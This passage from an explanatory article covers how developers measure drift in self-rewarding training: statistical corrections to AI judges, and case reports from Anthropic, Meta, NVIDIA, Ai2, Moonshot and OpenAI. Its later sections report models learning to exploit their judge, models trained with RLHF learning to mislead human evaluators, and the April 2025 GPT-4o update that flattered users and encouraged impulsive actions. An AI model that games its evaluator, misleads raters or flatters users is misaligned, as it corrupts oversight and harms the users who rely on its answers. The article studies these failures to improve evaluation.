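For example, an AI judge accepts 62% of 5,000 answers. On 200 other answers that people also check, its acceptance rate is 9 percentage points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate for the 5,000 answers is 62 − 9 = 53%.

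The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree on individual answers. Each checked item contributes +1 if only the judge accepts it, −1 if only the person does, and 0 if they agree. The average of the squares of these numbers is the disagreement rate D, and their mean is the bias B, so their variance is D − B². With n answers in the large set and m in the checked set, the variance of the estimate is

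p(1 − p)/n + (D − B²)/m.

The table applies this to the example and to a better judge, which disagrees with people on 10% of answers and overstates by 4 points.

| | 25% disagreement | 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge's average | 62% | 62% |
| Corrected estimate | 53% | 58% |
| Margin with PPI | 6.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Margin with the 200 human labels alone | 6.9 points | 6.8 points |
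| Margin with tuned PPI | 6.0 points | 4.3 points |

With 25% disagreement, the 5,000 AI verdicts add nothing, and the developer could have just averaged the 200 human labels. The size of the bias matters much less than the disagreement rate. A judge that overstates by 9 points because it makes the same kind of error on 9% of answers is much easier to correct than one that makes many errors in both directions, even if those errors cancel out.

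The last row shows a refinement called PPI++, which gives the AI verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = (human average on the checked set) + λ × (AI average on the large set − AI average on the checked set).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is about 0.5 for the weaker judge and 0.8 for the better one.

Detecting drift still takes a lot of human work. With the better judge and 5,000 AI verdicts per round, ordinary PPI needs about 880 new human labels per round for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall. Without the AI verdicts, it would take more than 1,500 human labels.

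### How much human labelling a judge can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

The better judge in the example exceeds that limit, making 200 human labels as useful as about 450. It can do this because it agrees with people on 90% of answers, while the model it evaluates writes an acceptable answer only 58% of the time. A judge is less likely to have such an advantage in self-rewarding training, because it has the same weights as the model it evaluates. A model may be better at recognising good answers than at writing them, but a developer would need human labels to know that.

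Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, asked when correcting an AI judge is better than spending all the human labels on a direct estimate. They used a different correction, which first estimates the share of good answers that the judge accepts, q₁, and the share of bad answers that it rejects, q₀. The corrected estimate is then

(p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

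Their result implies that if q₀ and q₁ are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to be worthwhile, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are good. If both are 90%, the correction is worthwhile only when between 17% and 83% of the answers are good.

This condition is stricter than the one for PPI. The next table uses the formulas of Lee and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. It assumes 200 human labels, unlimited AI verdicts, and a model whose answers are good half the time. The human labels alone would give a margin of error of 6.9 points.

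| Judge's accuracy on good and bad answers | Error-rate correction | PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15.9 points | 7.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 80% | 9.2 points | 6.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 90% | 5.2 points | 4.4 points | 4.2 points |

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Arena. None met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. Part of the difference may come from the human labels, because a judge that disagrees with an Arena vote is marked wrong even when most other users would also disagree with that vote. Lee and colleagues also estimated the Arena win rates of six models, using a tenth of the human labels to correct the estimates. The correction removed most of the bias, but the 95% intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

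*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a more practical success in product search. Adding 60,000 AI verdicts to 30 human-labelled searches reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give alone. The AI verdicts cost $946, a high price for the equivalent of 18 more labelled searches. But 3,000 verdicts worked almost as well and would have cost about $47 at the same rate. The benefit levelled off at about 100 AI verdicts per human-labelled search, because beyond that point nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the human-labelled set.

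The same method ranked three versions of a live search system using 100 human labels, which took experts two hours to produce, and a test on real customers confirmed the ranking. Uncorrected AI scores could not distinguish the versions. Divekar doesn't report how much the versions differed in quality, so the result doesn't show that 100 labels would be enough to detect a small decline.

Developers with few labels can also accept a little bias for a more stable estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then keeps the estimate consistent with those ranges. When answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce.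 The added bias would do little harm to drift tracking if it stayed the same every round, but it may vary if the judge's errors change.

### Correcting with an earlier round's labels

Since new labels are expensive, a developer might check 200 answers in round one and keep using the result to correct later scores. This can hide the drift that the test is supposed to detect.

In the next example, people accept 60% of the answers in round one and 50% in round three. The judge accepts 90% of the good answers in every round. It also accepts 30% of the bad answers in round one and 50% in round three, perhaps because training has taught the model to write bad answers that the judge accepts.

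| | Round one | Round three, same judge errors | Round three, model exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share people accept | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| AI judge's average | 66% | 60% | 70% |
| PPI with round-one labels | 60% | 54% | 64% |
| Error-rate correction with round-one labels | 60% | 50% | 67% |

If only the share of good answers changes and the judge's error rates stay the same, the error-rate correction of Lee and colleagues gives the right answer with old labels, while PPI misses part of the fall. They rightly count this as an advantage of their method. But a self-feedback loop trains the model to score well with the judge, so we should expect the error rates to change. When they do, both corrections show an improvement that did not happen, and the error-rate correction is further off.

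Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind when comparing two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one AI judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same set of error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

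The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, which made the correction unstable. The judge was better on mathematics questions, but the shared correction still placed Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model, although the two were almost level.

Fiedler compared two unrelated models rather than two rounds of one model. Successive rounds have more in common, so the judge's error rates may differ less between them. But a loop also trains the model against that judge, which could widen the difference. His advice to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model also applies to rounds. A developer who can collect only a few new labels could at least use them to check whether the old error rates still hold.

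### Reusing a test set until training fits it

A test set can also lose its value when developers use it to make decisions. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good, and a developer keeps the one with the highest score on 200 human-judged answers. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the chosen version's score will be about 5 points too high on average, enough to hide a five-point fall. The effect is smaller if all the versions answer the same prompts, because they share some of the same error.

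The same thing happens more slowly when a developer adjusts the judge's instructions or the training data after each result and keeps the changes that raise the score. Shen and colleagues give this kind of over-optimisation as one reason benchmarks become less reliable. For the same reason, the labelled validation set that Shafayat and colleagues recommend for deciding when to stop training can't also serve as an unbiased final test.

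Developers have to keep the checked items out of the judge's training data, or PPI will underestimate the judge's bias. Pham and colleagues' correction of the training loss has the same requirement.

Developers can avoid most of this by keeping two test sets. They can use one in every round to choose model versions and decide when to stop training, and use the other only occasionally, with new prompts each time. The second set needs most of the human labels if it is meant to detect small changes.

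### Unbalanced examples in the judge's prompt

A change to the judge's prompt can look like a change in the model. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used the same set of answers to questions about videos throughout and varied only the four examples in the judge's prompt, of which three, two or one were acceptances. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and two people checked 200 answers from each of two datasets.

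| Acceptances among the four examples | Judge accepts, NExT-QA | Judge accepts, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (two sets of examples) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three examples of accepted answers raised the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, while three examples of rejected answers did not lower it. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. The researchers suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting answers, a tendency that examples of acceptance reinforced and examples of rejection had to overcome first.

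Only one set of examples had three acceptances, and it also covered a different mix of question types. In an experiment with a single example in the prompt, accepted examples gave scores 5 to 7 points higher than rejected ones, which supports the direction of the effect. Claude Opus 4.7 settled the 14% to 15% of cases where the two people disagreed, so the human consensus partly reflects a model's judgment.

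This could happen by accident in a self-feedback loop. If a developer updates the judge's examples with recent answers and most of those are good, the prompt will end up containing mostly acceptances, and the score may jump even though the model hasn't improved. Keeping the examples balanced and unchanged between rounds helps prevent this and takes little extra work.

Balanced examples corrected the judge's average, but it still disagreed with the consensus on 30% to 41% of answers. At that rate, ordinary PPI would give a wider margin of error than the human labels alone.

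### When people accept wrong answers

All of these methods treat the human verdict as correct, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows why that can fail. Models trained on question answering and programming with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models' output was wrong.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Human ratings can therefore miss improvements as well as declines.

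Suppose people accept every right answer. In round one, 60% of the answers are right and people also accept 10% of the wrong ones, so they approve 64% of all answers. By round three, only 50% are right, but the wrong ones have become more convincing and people accept 30% of them, so approval rises to 65% even though accuracy has fallen. Collecting more ratings would only measure the 65% more precisely, and PPI would correct the AI judge's estimate towards it.

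The wool example carries the same risk. A rater who knows little about wool may prefer answer B because its seven numbered steps look thorough, without noticing the hot rinse. Giving raters tools and more time should help, as it did for the annotators in the project by Liu and colleagues. Developers can also include questions with known answers in every round's test and record how often raters accept the model's wrong answers to them. If that share rises, a stable approval rate is not evidence that the model has stayed the same.

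## What developers report about human data in deployed systems

In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic and Meta had people compare answers from their latest models about once a week. Several developers later described preference data that came almost entirely from models, with people supplying a small set of ratings, some grading criteria or just the prompts. These reports are better evidence of how much human data went into a model than of how that data affected it.

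### Weekly relabelling in 2022 and 2023

Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's 2022 assistant, which had 52 billion parameters, and chose between two answers at each turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides their comparisons into three batches by which models wrote the answers. The last column gives the final reward model's accuracy at predicting held-out human choices.

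| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Starting model, with an early reward model picking the best of several answers | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF models, updated weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The third batch took about five weeks. Each week, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture and used these to train new assistants.

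They did this because a reward model trained on early answers has seen few very good ones, and its scores become less reliable as the assistant learns to write answers that score highly. To test this, they split their earlier comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained an assistant against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward models began to disagree, and the one used to train the assistant gave higher scores.

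The researchers also ran a controlled test of fresh labels. They trained one assistant on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the first batch and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant, which is good evidence that new human comparisons were more useful than the same number of old ones. But both assistants learned from human labels, so the test does not show whether AI labels on the same new answers would have worked as well. The newer answers were also better, and the researchers thought the quality of their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project.

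The set-up also differed from a self-rewarding loop because the researchers trained a new assistant each week instead of continuing from the last one, so errors in one assistant's weights did not pass directly to the next. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, restarting this way mostly stopped an implanted trait from growing, without any new human labels.

Weekly labels could not correct the crowdworkers' own mistakes. They often preferred answers with broken web links, and the researchers had not expected them to check many facts. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

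Meta used the same approach on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic's three batches combined. Annotators supplied them in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. The researchers warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model's answers change, so they gathered comparisons of the latest version's answers before each round of tuning. They cite earlier research for this warning and do not report an otherwise identical run without the new comparisons.

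Even with all this data, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched only 63.2% of held-out human choices on Meta's own test. It matched 80.7% when annotators had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% when they had seen almost no difference. Accuracy was still rising as Meta added data.

Meta needed only 27,540 written examples of its own. It stopped collecting them at that point and left out millions from other sources. When the researchers checked 180 examples by hand, the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so they shifted more of the annotation work to comparing answers. People who can no longer write better answers than the model may still be able to tell which of its answers is better.

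Meta continued this approach with Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human comparisons. Annotators could also edit the answer they had chosen, and Meta gave them harder prompts as the model improved. The reward model trained on every comparison collected so far, but DPO used only the latest batches. That choice fits Chen, Liu and colleagues' finding that Zephyr got much worse after two rounds of training on old pairs alone.

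### Nemotron-4 340B: 20,000 human items

NVIDIA used a small set of human labels to produce a much larger set of AI labels for Nemotron-4 340B. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the whole alignment process used only about 20,000 human-annotated items, and models generated over 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

NVIDIA used half of the human items as examples for fine-tuning. The other 10,000 came from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA used these ratings to train a reward model, which then chose the preferred and rejected answers for most of the synthetic pairs. For questions with known or checkable answers, the researchers used the correct answer or a checking program instead. One stage of preference training used 160,000 examples and the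 next used 300,000.

The researchers had first tried prompting a language model to compare answers. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, that judge was right 54% of the time, close to chance, while the reward model was right 87% of the time. This gap probably overstates the value of the human ratings, because the prompted judge was weak. Three versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also without training on HelpSteer2, scored between 70% and 75% on the same category. The reward model's remaining lead could come from the human ratings, from its 340-billion-parameter base model or from both.

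The figure of 20,000 also leaves out some human work. The report lists other training data, including human-annotated questions about documents and part of PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions. Some prompts came from real users' conversations. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, another company's model, generated the first round of synthetic data, and NVIDIA's total excludes any human data used to train that model.

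NVIDIA repeated the process with better models, training an intermediate version of Nemotron on Mixtral's data and then using that version to generate data for the next. The later model outperformed Mixtral, so its first teacher's ability did not limit it. But NVIDIA was still pretraining the base model at the time, and each round of alignment started from a stronger checkpoint. The improvement therefore came partly from more pretraining, which a self-rewarding loop does not include.

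The final stage was closer to such a loop. It had three rounds of preference training, each starting from the previous round's model and using it as the reference model.

| Test | Before | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| IFEval, all instructions followed | 61.7% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| GSM8K | 88.5% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 92.3% |

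Most of the gain came in the first round, and there was no clear decline afterwards. NVIDIA used a modified loss designed to match the size of the reward model's score difference between two answers. With ordinary DPO, it had seen some benchmark scores improve while others fell. So the loss, as well as the human-trained reward model, may explain the stability.

People judged only the final model. On 136 prompts, it won 28.2% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4 and lost 25.2%. These percentages are consistent with three judgements per prompt, or 408 in total, and the three-point lead would then have a margin of error of at least seven points. Human ratings after each round would have been better evidence about drift.

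### Tulu 3 and its successors

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes preference training without new human labels. Four models from a larger pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the rejected one. A few datasets used other methods, such as pairing a good answer with one that broke an instruction.

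The final mixture had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. People still influenced the data through the prompts. About a third of the prompts in the larger mixture came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT.

Ai2 also compared its synthetic data with existing datasets. It took prompts from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which have human labels, and from UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels, and generated new answers and labels for them. Models trained on the new data did better on benchmarks than models trained on the original data, which gives developers a practical reason to choose the synthetic data. But the comparison does not show that GPT-4o's labels were better than people's, because the answers were also new and came from a more up-to-date pool of models.

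In another of their tests, five AI judges labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, and models trained on these labels had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. The choice of AI judge evidently made little difference on these benchmarks. With human labels for the same answers, the test could also have compared human and AI feedback.

Ai2's next generation of models relied even less on direct judgements of answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses delta learning, which assumes that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is. A strong model writes the preferred answer and a much weaker one writes the rejected answer, so nobody has to compare them. The researchers say earlier work mainly treated preference training as a way to match human values and preferences, and they also use it to improve reasoning.

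An outside analysis, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), describes Olmo 3's DPO data as follows:

- 125,000 pairs with a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B
- 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged
- 10,000 pairs from longer synthetic conversations.

The analysis measured sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user, after each stage of training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to a lower rate than training only on the pairs from a strong and a weak model. Choosing the preferred answer by which model wrote it can therefore teach a model other traits besides the quality developers intended. Models produced both kinds of pair, so this comparison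 cannot show whether human labels would have prevented the rise.

Other developers can reuse such data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a preference dataset from the Olmo 3 project, where the preferred answers again come from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The report mentions no human preference labels for this stage.

At first, DPO lowered Instella-MoE's accuracy on benchmarks. The same training did not harm a model of conventional design, which suggests that poor synthetic labels were not the cause. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many internal subnetworks. The developers suspected the settings that spread work evenly among these subnetworks, because those settings suited the faster learning of earlier stages. With the settings off, DPO improved helpfulness while preserving reasoning.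 The problem was in the training software, and collecting more human labels would have been an expensive way to address it.

### Kimi K2's self-critic

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used a self-rewarding loop to train Kimi K2, a large model released in 2025. For mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable results, much of the reward came from programs or known answers. For tasks such as creative writing, Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers and ranked them.

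People contributed to this loop at several points. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the model as a judge on a mix of public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, the model judged its own answers against rubrics. Moonshot's data team wrote some of these for particular kinds of request, while others stated general values or aimed to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot also mixed hand-picked, high-quality examples into reinforcement learning, a form of replay meant to keep the model from forgetting them.

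Moonshot kept updating the critic with the changing model's latest answers to checkable tasks, on the theory that a critic that gets better at recognising correct answers will also judge subjective ones better. If the critic had started to favour long mathematical solutions that were wrong, for example, the checked results would count against that preference, and the critic might then also give lower scores to overlong answers to subjective questions. But no program can check whether a user would prefer a shorter answer, so a preference for length that does no harm in mathematics could survive the updates.

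Moonshot's training penalized divergence from the previous version of the model, not the original, so the penalty was unlikely to limit drift over a long run. Any lasting limit had to come from the rubrics, the replayed examples and the updates to the critic.

Moonshot does not say how many of the preference labels came from people, how many rubrics people wrote or how many hand-picked examples it used. It also does not report the effect of updating the critic separately from that of the rubrics. Kimi K2 shows that a developer can build such a loop into a large model, but outsiders cannot tell which part kept the loop working or how well the critic agreed with people by the end of training.

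### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of drift in a deployed system is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The drift followed a change that gave one kind of human feedback more influence.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May was less definite. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using user feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the problem, but OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no results from a training run without it.

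The model's results on automated tests before release generally looked good, including on tests of its behaviour. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk and were studying related problems. The small share of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it.

This trial was not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI says such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the company tested the model with the same kind of signal it had used to train it. If users reward flattery, both the training and the trial will favour a flattering model.

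Several expert testers, experienced staff who talked to each new model before release, thought this one's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Their impressions conflicted with the favourable tests, and OpenAI released the model because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

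The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce the harm, the company changed the system prompt that night, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

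OpenAI then announced changes to how it approves releases. It would treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them exactly and user trials looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, the company had said it would revise how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

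User ratings and expert review are both human data, but they measure different things. If an assistant praises a user's plan to rinse her wool jumper in hot water, she may give the answer a thumbs-up before the jumper shrinks, whereas an expert tester who knows about wool can mark it down at once. But users are better judges of whether an answer suited their needs. The value of ratings to developers therefore depends on what each group can see and when it judges the answer, as well as on how many ratings they collect.

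The episode is weaker evidence that expert review would have prevented the problem. The testers' concerns were vague, and the company has not said how many testers had them or how often similar concerns had been false alarms. It also has not reported how much more sycophantic the model became, or whether people or models produced the labels for the main reward.

### The missing comparison

None of these developers published results for the same model trained without its human data, so their reports cannot show whether that data prevented drift. With Llama 2, for instance, each batch of fresh comparisons also made the reward model's training set larger, so the effect of fresh data can't be separated from the effect of more data.

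Comparing developers doesn't show how much human data is needed either. Llama 2 used about 1.4 million new human comparisons and Tulu 3 used none, but Tulu 3 started from Llama 3.1, a later and stronger pretrained model. It also learned from answers by other companies' models, which had often already learned from human feedback. GPT-4o's judgements, for example, may reflect preferences from earlier human labels that Ai2 neither collected nor counted.

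Developers also choose which models to release. If a training run drifts badly, they usually fix or abandon it, and the public may never hear about it. Published methods therefore come mostly from models that turned out well, and these methods would look fairly safe even if some often failed. The public learned about the GPT-4o update because OpenAI had already released it.
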